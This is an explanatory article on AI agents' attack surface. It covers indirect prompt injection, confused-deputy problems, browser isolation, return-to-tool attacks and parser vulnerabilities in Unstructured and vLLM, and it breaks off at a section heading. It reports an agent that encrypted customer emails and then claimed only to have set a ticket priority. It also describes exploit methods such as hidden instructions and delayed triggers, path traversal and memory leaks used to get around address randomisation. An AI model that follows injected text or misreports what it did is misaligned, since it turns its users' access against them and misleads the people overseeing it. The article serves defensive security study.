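# Untrusted documents, web pages and dependencies as an attack surface of AI agents

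## What agents read, and what they are allowed to do

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads input, calls software tools, reads the results and picks the next call until the task is finished or something stops it. People use agents to answer email, write programs and look things up on the web. To do this work, an agent needs access to its user's accounts, files and credentials. It also has to read a lot that strangers wrote, since anyone can send an email, publish a web page or upload a software package to a public registry.

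A system's attack surface is the set of places where an outsider can put something that the system will process. For an agent, this includes old, well-studied software such as PDF readers, browsers and package managers. It also includes the model, which receives its instructions in the same ordinary language that outsiders write in.

### The loop and the software around it

A language model only produces text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, runs its tools and holds its credentials. At each turn, the harness combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier tool calls into one input and sends it to the model. The reply may contain a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments (for example, "read file" with the file's location). The harness runs the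 tool, perhaps after asking the user, and adds the result to the input for the next turn.

Some tools come with the harness, and others come from tool servers. A tool server is a program that offers tools to an agent, usually over a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Third parties write many of these servers. A server may run on the user's machine or on someone else's, and it often holds its own credential, such as a database password.

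A component's authority is everything it can read, change or send, whether through its own permissions or through accounts and keys it holds. The model has no authority of its own, but it has the harness's for as long as the harness carries out its calls. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey of agent security by Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), concludes from this that operators should treat the model as an untrusted generator of code, check its output before anything executes, and assume that it may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

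### One errand, step by step

Suppose an office manager asks the agent on her laptop to summarise an invoice a supplier emailed her, check the price against the supplier's web page, and install a small package that turns the supplier's price list into a spreadsheet. Products handle such requests differently, but one arrangement is common.

The harness calls a mail tool, which presents an access token to the mail service and downloads the attachment. That token often gives access to the whole mailbox and may also allow sending. The attachment is a PDF, so it needs a parser, which is code that turns raw bytes into a structure other software can use. Here the parser has to find the words among fonts, images and layout commands. If it is a library inside the harness's own process (a running program with its own memory), it can access everything the harness can: the mail token, the model's API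 key, and every file that the manager's account can open. A safer harness runs the parser in a separate container that holds only the PDF. Some products upload the PDF and parse it on the vendor's servers, which moves that risk off the laptop, but the model still receives the invoice's text.

For the price check, the harness controls a web browser. A restricted process inside the browser parses the page and runs its scripts, and the harness extracts text or takes a screenshot for the model. What the agent can reach depends mostly on the browser profile. A fresh profile has no logins, while the manager's everyday profile has session cookies, the tokens that keep a user signed in, for her bank, her employer and every other site she hasn't logged out of.

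The agent installs the package through a command shell. A tool such as pip or npm downloads an archive from a public registry, unpacks it, and often runs an installation script supplied by the package's author. These steps run as ordinary processes under the manager's user account, with access to any keys in her configuration files. The attack doesn't require a parser bug, because a package is already a program, and its author's code runs on the manager's laptop once the agent installs and uses it.

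### Least privilege and the confused deputy

A parser needs read access to only one file to extract the text of an invoice. If it can also reach the mail token, it has far more access than it needs, which violates the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder set out this principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), writing that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it also leaves fewer programs to audit when a question of misuse comes up. Levchenko was still teaching from the original page in 2017 in *CSE 127*, a university course on computer security.

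In a system made of several parts, the principle leads to privilege boundaries, which are meant to stop a less trusted component from using the authority of a more trusted one. The container around the PDF parser is one such boundary. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted every access to every object to be checked, and they noted that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. This is difficult with an agent because when the harness receives a call to send an email, it can verify that the model produced the call, but not whether the idea came from the user or from page four of the invoice.

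The classic account of this kind of trouble is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Any Tymshare customer could run its compiler (a program that translates other programs) and name a file to receive the debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One day a customer named the billing file to receive the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

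It's hard to find the bug in this story. Hardy points out that the code that wrote the output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when the operators added the licence. Checking file names would not have been an easy fix, because customers had good reasons to send output to other directories and the billing file wasn't the only sensitive one. The compiler had authority from both the customer and the operators, but no way to specify which authority it was using for a given write. A program with legitimate authority is a confused deputy when someone who lacks that authority gets the program to use it for them.

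Hardy proposed replacing file names with capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify an object and grant the right to use it. The customer would then have had to supply a capability for the output file, and he had none for the billing records.

The agent on the manager's laptop is a deputy in this sense, and it is more exposed than the compiler. The compiler took one file name from an outsider, in a slot meant for file names, whereas the agent reads whole pages of text written by strangers, and any sentence in them could affect what it does next.

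### Why parsers are a standard target

A parser for a complex format has to handle whatever bytes it receives, and an attacker can choose all of them. Many parsers are also written in C or C++, which mostly leave it to the programmer to keep the program within the memory it has set aside. Suppose an image file declares a width of 100 pixels and then supplies 5,000. A careless parser reserves room for 100 and writes the rest over whatever lies next to it in memory. This is one form of memory corruption. Another common form is use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory that it has already released and that now holds something else. Often the program just crashes. But the overwritten memory may include the addresses that determine which code runs next, and an attacker who arranges the bytes well enough can make the process run the attacker's code with all of the process's permissions.

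The best figures come from browsers. In *SoK*, a survey of browser flaws, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified 2,233 reports of memory corruption in Chrome and Firefox from 2016 to 2025. They attribute 67% of the exploit chains observed in real attacks on consumer devices to memory corruption in browser code. The report counts depend on where people look for bugs, and they are a poor measure of how often attackers use any particular bug.

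The survey does show the value of running a parser in a low-privilege process. Zheng and colleagues found 166 reports of bugs in Chrome's PDF engine, all of them confined to such a process. Of 170 reports about images, fonts, video and similar binary input, 135 were also confined this way. Reports in this binary class fell from 68 in 2016 to single digits after 2018, as browsers dropped Flash and automated testing of the libraries improved. A harness that loads a PDF library directly into its own process may benefit from the testing, but it loses the confinement.

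Path traversal needs no memory error. Software that saves files into a folder usually builds the location by joining the folder's name to the file's name. If the file's name contains steps that lead up the directory tree, the result lies outside the folder. An archive can contain an entry with such a name, and an unpacking program that doesn't check names will write that entry wherever the attacker chooses, for instance over a script that the computer runs at the next login. An attacker can use the same method to make a program read a file outside the folder, such as a key file. As in the compiler example, an outsider supplies a name and the program uses it with its own rights. Dehghantanha lists traversal among the classic bugs that return when an agent's tools don't adequately check the arguments they receive.

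### What a browser keeps apart

Web pages are untrusted documents that can contain untrusted programs, so browser makers have had to work harder than most on handling untrusted content. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) describes browser security as depending on a sandbox, which isolates web content from the user's device, and on the same-origin policy, which isolates websites from one another.

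*Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) describes how Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, runs a single privileged browser process above many restricted ones. The restricted processes include the sandboxed renderers, which parse web pages and run their scripts. The browser process owns the cookie store, the user's profile and the saved passwords. A renderer that needs something privileged, such as a file, has to request it by sending a message. An attacker who takes over a renderer therefore needs a sandbox escape, a further exploit that gives access to the rest of the machine. Attackers usually escape through these messages. Zheng and colleagues found 207 reports about ordinary messages between browser processes, of which 173 ended in corrupted memory in a high-privilege process. An attacker can also target the operating system's kernel directly.

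The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops one website from reading or changing another's content. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port. If the manager has her bank open in one tab and an attacker's page in another, scripts on the attacker's page can't read her balance, even if that page embeds the bank's page in a frame.

For years, the policy often depended on the renderer being secure. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* explains that Chrome often put several sites in one renderer process and relied on that process to keep them apart. An attacker who took over a renderer could access the current site and often, according to *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer (Extended Version)* (2020), "any other sites the browser has credentials for".

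Site isolation gives each website its own process. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google built it into Chrome. The browser process ties each renderer to one site, blocks its access to other sites' cookies and stored passwords, and filters out most of their sensitive data before it reaches the renderer. This increased memory use by 9 to 13% and page-load time by less than 2.25%. Site isolation has been on by default for all sites in desktop Chrome since version 67. On Android, where memory is scarcer, it covers the sites that users log into.

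The guarantee has limits. A site can include several origins, so pages on different subdomains of one company can still share a process, and a compromised library on one of them may reach the others. Pages can also still load images and scripts from other sites, as the web has always allowed. Finally, the guarantee depends on the operating system keeping processes apart.

The same-origin policy restricts scripts, so it doesn't stop an agent from reading a supplier's page and then typing into a bank's. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* that the agent can itself become an automated channel between origins. Users also have a reason to allow this, since an agent can't compare two shops without seeing both.

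### Instructions inside the data

Prompt injection began with chatbot users typing instructions that overrode the developer's, which mostly affected their own sessions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material the model will read, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker doesn't need access to the conversation. He can post a web page and wait for a search to retrieve it, email someone whose assistant reads the inbox, or leave text in a code repository that a programming assistant draws on.

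Greshake and colleagues tried this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they built on GPT-4. When the Bing sidebar was open in the Edge browser, instructions on a page affected the model even if they were invisible to the user. These demonstrations on early 2023 systems show that the attack is possible, but they don't show how often it works because no success rates were reported.

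The attack is possible because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. A harness can put labels around the invoice's text, and developers can train models to respect the labels, but the model still interprets label and text together. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call this failure "instruction boundary collapse". Greshake and colleagues compare processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code. The comparison describes the consequences well but the reliability less well, because a processor executes whatever valid instruction comes next, whereas a model may ignore an injected sentence on one run and follow it on another.

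### Three routes to the agent's authority

In the code route, hostile input runs the attacker's code, either by exploiting a software flaw or by arriving as a program. The supplier's invoice might contain a malformed font that corrupts the PDF library's memory, allowing the attacker's code to copy the mail token out of the harness's process.

In an attack through content, all the software works as designed, but hostile text or data leads the model to misuse its authority. For example, an invoice might contain an instruction in white text to send last month's correspondence to an outside address, and the agent sends it with its own mail tool.

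In a mixed chain, the attacker first runs code in a weak component and then uses that access to give the agent instructions. For example, he might take over the renderer process that displays the supplier's page. The sandbox would keep him from the manager's mailbox, but he could rewrite the page so that the agent reads a request to forward her mail. He doesn't have to escape the sandbox, because the agent runs outside it and already has the mailbox open.

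## How an attack on an agent differs from an attack on the same software alone

Attackers were exploiting browsers and document readers long before agents used them, so the useful comparison is between the same software with and without an agent.

*Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer (Extended Version)* describes a typical attack on a browser alone. Alice clicks a link to Trudy's site. The page embeds an audio or video file that exploits a bug in one of the browser's media-decoding libraries, and Trudy's code starts running in the renderer process. To reach Alice's files, Trudy then needs a second bug to escape the sandbox. The table compares this attack with the same attack on a browser with an agent, and with an attack that uses only text.

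| Step | Browser without an agent | Same browser with an agent | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Alice opens Trudy's page, which embeds a malformed media file | Alice's agent opens the same page during an errand | Trudy files a support ticket that contains instructions |
| Control of the first component | A bug in the media library lets Trudy's code run in the renderer | The same bug, with the same result | Unnecessary: the software passes the ticket to the model, as it should |
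| Crossing the privilege boundary | A second bug, in the browser process or the operating system | A forged order, or a rewritten page, that the agent accepts | The model follows the ticket, and the harness runs its tool calls |
| Use of authority | Trudy's code reads files and cookies as Alice | The agent reads Alice's mail with the access it already has | The agent queries a database through its own account |
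| Exit of the data | Trudy's code sends it to her server | The agent opens an address on Trudy's site that contains the data | The agent writes it into a reply that Trudy can read |

The two browser attacks differ mainly at the privilege boundary. An ordinary browser process checks whatever a renderer sends against fixed rules. The agent's job is to act on the page's content, so Trudy may not need the second bug. *Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the agent version, without a sandbox escape, on an old release of Chromium, as a later section describes.

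Even without an agent, Trudy does not always need the second bug. Site isolation keeps her code away from other sites, but the media library still shares a process with whatever page embeds the file. If she can upload her video to a social network where Alice has an account, the first exploit may be enough to take over Alice's session there.

### What a component may do, and what others will do for it

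For any component c, let D(c) be the set of actions it may take directly, with its own permissions, and let I(c) be the set of actions that other components will take because of its output. (This notation is not standard, and it is much cruder than the formal access-control models described later with the defences.) An attacker who controls c can cause any action in D(c) or I(c), and needs another flaw only if the goal lies outside both sets.

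If the PDF parser from the invoice errand runs in a container that holds a single file, D(parser) is tiny, because the parser can only read that file and return text. I(parser) includes everything the agent might do after reading that text, such as sending mail or installing a package. The container limits D(parser) but has no effect on I(parser). Similarly, in an ordinary browser, I(renderer) includes actions such as fetching the site's own images. If an agent with a mailbox uses the browser, I(renderer) also includes sending mail, even though the renderer's code is unchanged.

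Much of I(parser) is open to people who don't control the parser. A supplier who writes a hostile invoice already decides what an uncompromised parser will output. If he exploits the parser, his code can also output text that no invoice of his could otherwise produce. For example, it could alter the next supplier's invoice or fill in a field that the harness trusts more than the invoice's text.

The two cases also differ in certainty. The operating system will let the parser read its file every time, but the model will send the mail only with some probability.

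### Multiplying the odds

Suppose, for illustration, that Trudy's media exploit works half the time and her sandbox escape works one time in ten once she is in the renderer. Her chance of getting through both is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. If Alice's agent accepts a forged order nine times in ten, Trudy can use a forged order instead of the escape, which raises her chance to 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%.

She can also try both methods. If they fail independently, at least one works 91% of the time, and her overall chance is 45.5%. If the browser's developers then halve the success rate of escapes, Trudy's chance falls from 5% to 2.5% without an agent, but only from 45.5% to about 45.3% with one. Further work on the sandbox barely protects Alice until someone blocks the forged orders. A harness that rejects all of them would bring Trudy back to 5%, plus any chance she gains by rewriting the page in the hope that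 the model follows it.

An attack through content does not require a software exploit, so its probability of success is not multiplied by the probability that an exploit works. If an agent follows the instructions in 1% of hostile documents, the chance that it follows those in at least one of 100 independent hostile documents is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The 100 attempts may not be independent, because the same model reads all 100 documents. In the extreme case, 1% of hostile texts always work on that model and the rest never do, so sending one text 100 times succeeds 1% of the time, not the 63% calculated for independent attempts. More generally, if the success rate p varies from one attack to another, the average of (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that all n attempts fail, is never lower than (1 − average p)ⁿ, so assuming independence overstates how much repetition helps.

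Published tests of Anthropic's Claude models show the effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security firm Gray Swan, which used attacks it rated as very strong. VentureBeat took its figures for Opus 4.6, tested as an agent that operates a graphical interface, from Anthropic's system card. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, quoting another Anthropic system card. The tests differ, so the rows below don't rank the models. The fourth column is calculated from the second.

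| Model | Success in one attempt | Attempts | Success if attempts were independent | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The gap is small after a few attempts and large after many, as one would expect if some attacks are hopeless however often the attacker repeats them. (The single-attempt rates for the two newest models are rounded, so those rows are rough.)

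The chance that an attack will fail is only partial protection, because the attacker can see what failed and rewrite the text. In TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* (2026), researchers at the security company Trend Micro went through seven versions of one hostile ticket, with a chatbot's help, before it worked reliably. A text that works on one user's agent will also tend to work on other users' agents. If an attacker emails a million agents and each has a 1% chance of obeying, the expected number of victims is 10,000 whether or not the outcomes are independent. If they are independent, nearly every such campaign will have about 10,000 victims, but if they are perfectly correlated, each campaign has a 99% chance of no victims and a 1% chance of a million.

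An attack's success also depends on the environment the model works in. VentureBeat reports that the attack on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. In the graphical interface with safeguards on, it succeeded in 57.1% of tests by the 200th attempt. An operator can therefore learn little about a particular agent from a single injection rate for its model.

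### Persistence, traces and repairs

To survive a restart, conventional malware has to leave something on the machine, such as a script that runs at login. An attack on an agent can persist as text. Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort attacks by where they persist. An attack from a hostile web page usually lasts one session, while one from a poisoned document lasts as long as the document stays in the search index the agent consults. An instruction saved in the agent's long-term memory can come back in any later conversation, and a compromised dependency can return with every update. Reinstalling the operating system would not remove a memory stored on the vendor's servers.

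Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, divide attacks on language-model applications into seven stages modelled on conventional intrusions. The stages don't always occur in the same order. A conventional attacker studies the target before breaking in, whereas a hostile prompt can make the model gather that information after the prompt has arrived. A prompt's effect can also be delayed. Some agents plan their actions before they read anything untrusted, and attackers get around this by planting an instruction that takes effect when the user next says "thanks". Brodt and colleagues examined 36 studies and incidents and found many that went through at least four stages (21 according to the abstract, 15 according to the introduction).

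Security products watch for signs of a memory exploit, which often crashes the software if it fails and may start an unfamiliar process or write an unfamiliar file if it succeeds. A failed prompt injection tends to leave an ordinary reply, and a successful one leaves a record of tool calls made from the agent's own account. In one of TrendAI's tests, an agent encrypted every customer's email address and then reported only that it had set a support ticket's priority to 3.

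TrendAI sometimes overstates how hard such attacks are to detect by calling them invisible. An agent that sorts tickets has no reason to install an encryption extension, and TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* (2026) itself lists a rule that would raise an alarm if one did. TrendAI's suggestion that investigators might recover the encryption passphrase from the write-ahead log of PostgreSQL, the database in that test, is doubtful because this log records changes to the data, not the text of commands. Even a log of every database command would not show why the agent issued it. To find that out, the operator needs a separate log of every tool call, with the text that the agent had just read.

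Failed attempts can also help defenders. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C (2025) expects most attackers to need several tries and recommends looking for failed tool calls as an early sign of an attack.

Repairs also differ. A vendor can fix a bug in a media library, and the file that exploited it stops working on every updated machine. Training a model to resist injection lowers the success rate of attacks, but a differently worded one may still get through. Agents also contain plenty of ordinary software, and some attacks depend on bugs in it. TrendAI's first test used a database server with a flaw that Datadog had published in August 2025. The fix was simple, but a Docker image without it stayed online until early 2026, by which time people had downloaded the image more than 100,000 times.

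That flaw also shows how hard it is to score severity. The usual scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates a flaw from 0 to 10 based on factors such as whether the attacker needs an account and what they could read or change. A bug that lets someone write through a read-only query tool looks minor if only trusted staff can enter queries, but much worse if an agent will enter whatever a support ticket tells it to. Park (2026), in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, says that the bug stayed the same and its reachability changed. That's right, but Park overstates the point by calling the bug dormant, since the software was built to let language models query a database.

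To rate the severity of an injection itself, David C proposes assuming the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. This is a sensible upper bound, but it doesn't account for how often the attack works, and CVSS has no entry for a success rate, such as 2% of tests. Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest measures that an operator could compute from records of an agent's runs, such as an "Unsafe Action Rate" and a "Privilege Escalation Distance".

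### Return-to-tool

Park calls an attack "return-to-tool" when injected instructions make an agent use its authorised tools against the person or company it works for. He compares it to return-oriented programming, which attackers developed after operating systems stopped executing memory that holds data. An attacker who overflowed a buffer could no longer run code he had placed there, but he could still overwrite the addresses that tell the processor where to go next. With the right list of addresses, he could string together fragments of the program's own code, known as gadgets, to do what he wanted. Park likens the agent's tools to the gadgets and the hostile prompt to the list of addresses.

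TrendAI built three systems to demonstrate the attack. In the first, a support agent read a ticket containing instructions to copy secret access tokens into a comment thread visible to customers. Its database server was supposed to be read-only but accepted several commands in a single query, so the agent could close the read-only transaction and open an unrestricted one. In the second, the agent had permission to write to the database and encrypted customers' email addresses with the database's built-in functions. The third system processed passports for identity checks. Hidden text in an uploaded image led the agent to copy other customers' passport details into the attacker's record, which the website then showed the attacker to check.

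An attacker who manipulates an agent supplies no code of his own, so a defence that looks for foreign code finds nothing. *Mind the Web* (2025) makes the same point about Content Security Policy, which restricts the scripts that a web page may load and run. An agent that obeys a sentence on the page never triggers the policy, because nobody has injected a script.

The comparison with return-oriented programming is poor in other respects. Return-oriented programming starts from a memory error, whereas the encryption and passport attacks needed no software flaw, though the token theft relied on one that a patch would close. A list of gadget addresses has to fit a particular build of a program, but the hidden text in the passport image named no tools, and the model worked out which ones to use. A gadget is also a code fragment that nobody meant to be used on its own, while the operator gave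 the agent its tools on purpose. A closer precedent is Hardy's compiler, which overwrote the billing file with permission it legitimately had.

This matters for defences. One defence against return-oriented programming is to check that every jump goes somewhere the program is allowed to go. TrendAI recommends a similar check for agents, a proxy that allows only the database operations the task requires. The proxy would have stopped the encryption attack, but it would not have been enough to stop the passport attack, which consisted of reading and writing passport records, as the agent's job required. To stop that attack, the database also has to limit which customers' rows the agent can see.

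TrendAI tested how widely the passport attack worked by generating 200 hostile texts and trying each on 13 models. Most of the major vendors had at least one model that leaked some data in response to at least one text. This is good evidence that the vulnerability is widespread, but it doesn't show how likely an attack is to succeed against any given agent. TrendAI also designed the targets itself and sells security products.

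Park calls return-to-tool both a "subclass" of indirect prompt injection and a "new class" of attack. "Subclass" seems more accurate, since the term covers attacks that arrive through content and end in a tool call. The term is useful mainly because it separates what the attacker does with the agent from how the attacker's text reaches it.

### Is this a new class of flaw?

For decades, attackers have been able to use untrusted input to gain the authority of ordinary software. A mail scanner opens every attachment that strangers send to a company, before any employee clicks on anything. Antivirus engines have often parsed suspicious files with full control of the machine. In both cases, D(c) itself is large, and a single parser bug can be enough to give an attacker the program's authority.

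Two web attacks resemble an attack on an agent even more closely, because they need no memory error. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a web form, and the application inserts it into its own command. The database then executes the result with the application's rights. In cross-site request forgery, Trudy's page makes Alice's browser send a request to Alice's bank. The browser attaches her session cookie, so the bank carries out the request as if she had made it. The browser is a confused deputy, as Alice's agent might be.

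In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits describes its own attacks on agentic browsers as functionally similar to request forgery and to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs inside someone else's page. The firm blames inadequate isolation. In an interview published by the University of Washington, Kohlbrenner says that attacks on agents are, to some extent, the attacks one would use on a person, adapted for machines, though agents still fall for things that people wouldn't.

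Brodt and colleagues argue that the change is large enough to deserve a new name, "promptware", for prompts that behave like malware. They exclude memory-corruption attacks from the term. They say SQL injection mostly affects a database, while a hostile prompt can use any permission or tool that the application has. This contrast is slightly overstated, since SQL injection sometimes lets an attacker run code on the database server, as David C points out, but the general point holds. In the forgery example, Trudy can trigger only the short list of actions that the bank's site supports, whereas she may be able to make an agent use any of its tools, in any order she can describe.

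David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. That fix is the parameterised query, in which the programmer sends the command and the user's data to the database separately, so nothing the user types can be treated as part of the command. This works because a database handles commands and data as different kinds of thing. A language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens (the short pieces of text it works with) and predicts what comes next. Labels and training only add a distinction that the underlying system lacks.

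His article dates from December 2025, and models have improved since. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on browser agents running its own model, Opus 5, across 129 test scenarios. Even if the scenarios were independent and typical of real attacks, zero out of 129 would be consistent with a true success rate of about 2%. Progress is also uneven across companies. According to Schneier on Security, in the test where attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, they succeeded 16.5% of the time against the best model from any other company.

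None of this contradicts David C, because his claim is about guarantees. The same-origin policy stops a script from reading another site's page no matter how many times it tries. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that, in several products, the policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection once the agent can read both pages. A very low failure rate may be good enough for many purposes, but an attacker can keep trying.

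On the evidence so far, the flaw is old. The agent is a confused deputy, as Hardy's compiler was. The difference is that the remedy that worked for earlier versions, a strict separation between commands and data, isn't available inside the model. It is still available outside the model, where David C places most of his hope. He favours a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that had just opened the supplier's invoice would then have only the supplier's rights, which don't include sending the office manager's mail. The rule would stop the attack even if the model tried to follow the invoice's instructions. It would also complicate the rest of the errand, because the agent still has to install a package on the manager's laptop, which the supplier has no right to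 do either.

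## Document and media parsers that let a file run code

Reducing an agent's privileges after it opens a supplier's invoice limits what the model can do in response to what it reads. It doesn't protect against an attack on the parser, which processes the file before the model sees any of it, so a supplier who can make the parser run code doesn't need to manipulate the model's behavior.

The parser is often part of a pipeline set up long before the agent starts its task. Agents that answer questions about a company's documents usually depend on such a pipeline. It extracts each file's text, splits it into short chunks and converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It stores the embeddings in a vector database, where the agent later finds the chunks that best match a question. The pipeline runs unattended, so a malicious file can run code without anyone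 opening it.

### An attachment's name as a file path

Unstructured is an open-source library that extracts text from documents and splits it into chunks. In *DESTRUCTURED*, a report for the security company Cyera, Attias (2026) described a path traversal flaw in how the library handles Outlook emails saved as .msg files. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-64712 in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

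The library first extracts the email's text. For each attachment, it saves the file in a temporary folder, identifies the file type and runs the matching parser. The vulnerable versions appended the attachment's original name to the folder's path without checking the name for sequences such as "../", which lead up the directory tree. The sender chose both the name and the contents, so they could write any file anywhere the library's process had write access, overwriting any file already there.

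An attacker who can write a file may be able to run code, because computers run many files automatically. Attias mentions startup scripts, scheduled jobs, scripts in a web server's folder, and the list of keys that allow remote login. The maintainers' advisory, which Corgea reproduces in *Unstructured has Path Traversal via Malicious MSG Attachment*, adds configuration files and Python packages.

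Attias writes that a flaw of this kind "almost always leads to code execution", which is a little strong. In his main example, the attacker overwrites the administrator's list of login keys. That works only if the library runs as the administrator and the machine accepts remote logins, and a small container often has no login service or job scheduler. The Python packages are probably a better target there. The parser is a Python program, and if it can write to the folder that holds its packages, the attacker can replace a file there and his code will run the next time the program loads that file. A read-only file system with one writable scratch folder would leave the attacker very little to overwrite.

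According to the advisory, exploiting the flaw also requires the application to have attachment processing turned on. Turning it off was the simplest workaround for anyone who couldn't upgrade.

### Three months between the fix and the warning

Attias reported the flaw on 29 October 2025. The company behind the library acknowledged it on 6 November and released a fixed version, 0.18.18, the next day. By 1 December it had also fixed its hosted service, but it was withholding the CVE entry until large customers who ran the software on their own machines had upgraded. It gave the same reason for the delay on 29 December. On 1 February 2026, 95 days after his report, Attias told the company that he would publish on 8 February because users who weren't enterprise customers were still at risk. The company published the entry on 3 February, and Cyera published its report on 12 February.

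The repaired code was therefore public for 88 days before the CVE entry appeared. The change is easy to find (GitLab's *CVE-2025-64712* (2026) links to it), and anyone who compared the new release with the old one could have worked out the bug. During that time, tools that check an application's packages against the CVE catalogue could not flag it. Attias was right to set a date, because the delay gave the large customers time but left at risk everyone who stays on an old version until there is a reason to update.

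The US cybersecurity agency CISA marked exploitation as "none" on 4 February in the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-64712*. That was the day after publication and before Cyera's technical account, so it is weak evidence about what happened later. Attias reports no attacks either.

### Exposure inherited through document loaders

Many developers depend on Unstructured without having chosen it. LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular frameworks for building applications on language models, offer functions that load a document and return its text. Attias points out that some of these functions call Unstructured. Suppose the office manager's company buys an assistant whose developer used LangChain to load emails. LangChain passes the emails to Unstructured, and the developer may never have seen that name. Before the fix can protect the company, the developer has to allow the new version of Unstructured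 and rebuild the assistant, and the company has to install the result. If anyone in this chain has locked Unstructured to the old version, the company won't get the fix.

Attias of Cyera writes that 87% of the Fortune 1000 use Unstructured and that people download it more than 4 million times a month. He also counts about 10,000 files on GitHub that use the library directly, compared with about 100,000 that use LangChain's document loaders.

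None of these numbers measures how many systems were vulnerable. Download counts include automated builds that fetch the same package repeatedly, and LangChain has loaders for many formats besides Outlook's. An application was open to attack only if it accepted .msg files from outsiders and processed their attachments. Attias says the full reach is hard to measure, and his employer sells security products.

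### A video that takes over the model's server

Some parsers run on the server that runs the model. vLLM, a widely used program that loads a language model and answers requests for it, also has to decode images and video because many models now accept them. The flaw CVE-2026-22778, published on 2 February 2026, combined two bugs to let a video run commands on the server.

An attacker who can overwrite memory still needs the address of code to run. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) makes that address hard to find by loading a program's code at unpredictable places each time it starts. According to *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), vLLM leaked a memory address whenever someone sent it an invalid image. The image library's error message contained the address of the object that held the image, and vLLM passed the message on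 to the sender. That address lies at a roughly known distance from the standard C library, which contains code useful to attackers, so the leak cut the number of places to try from about 4 billion to about 8.

A wrong guess would probably crash the server, but operators often set servers to restart automatically, and the attacker could then ask for a fresh address. If each attempt has a one in eight chance of working, the attacker succeeds within 8 attempts about 66% of the time and within 20 about 93% of the time.

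The overflow was in the video decoder. vLLM handed videos to OpenCV, a library for processing images, which came with its own copy of the decoding software FFmpeg. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, sets out the arithmetic. Video formats usually store brightness at full resolution and colour at half the width and half the height. For a picture W pixels wide and H high, the brightness data takes up W × H bytes, and each set of colour data takes up a quarter of that. A video made of JPEG 2000 images can carry a header that reassigns these channels. The decoder obeyed a header that sent the brightness data to a buffer meant for colour, so the excess was

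W × H − (W/2 × H/2) = 0.75 × W × H bytes.

For a 150-by-64-pixel picture, the decoder wrote 9,600 bytes into a 2,400-byte buffer, and the extra 7,200 bytes overwrote the memory after it. With the right arrangement, this replaced the address of the function that the program calls to release the buffer. When the program tried to release the buffer, it ran the attacker's command instead.

The flaw affected vLLM from version 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1, and only on servers offering a model that accepts video. A default installation requires no authentication. According to the OSV entry, setting an API key didn't help because one route processed the request before checking the key. An outsider who could only put a video link where someone's agent would read it would have had a harder time, because the error message with the leaked address goes back to the sender of the request, normally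 the harness.

vLLM also inherited this flaw from a dependency. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* traces the overflow to a decoder flaw already listed as CVE-2025-9951. OpenCV bundled its own copy of FFmpeg, so updating the machine's FFmpeg would not have removed the vulnerability. The fixed version of vLLM strips addresses from error messages and uses a repaired OpenCV. For operators who couldn't upgrade, OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* suggested switching off the video model.

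After the disclosure, Orca Security wrote that nobody had publicly confirmed an attack using the flaw. A later entry from a vulnerability scanner, *vLLM 0.8.3*, marks it as absent from CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

### What control of a model server adds

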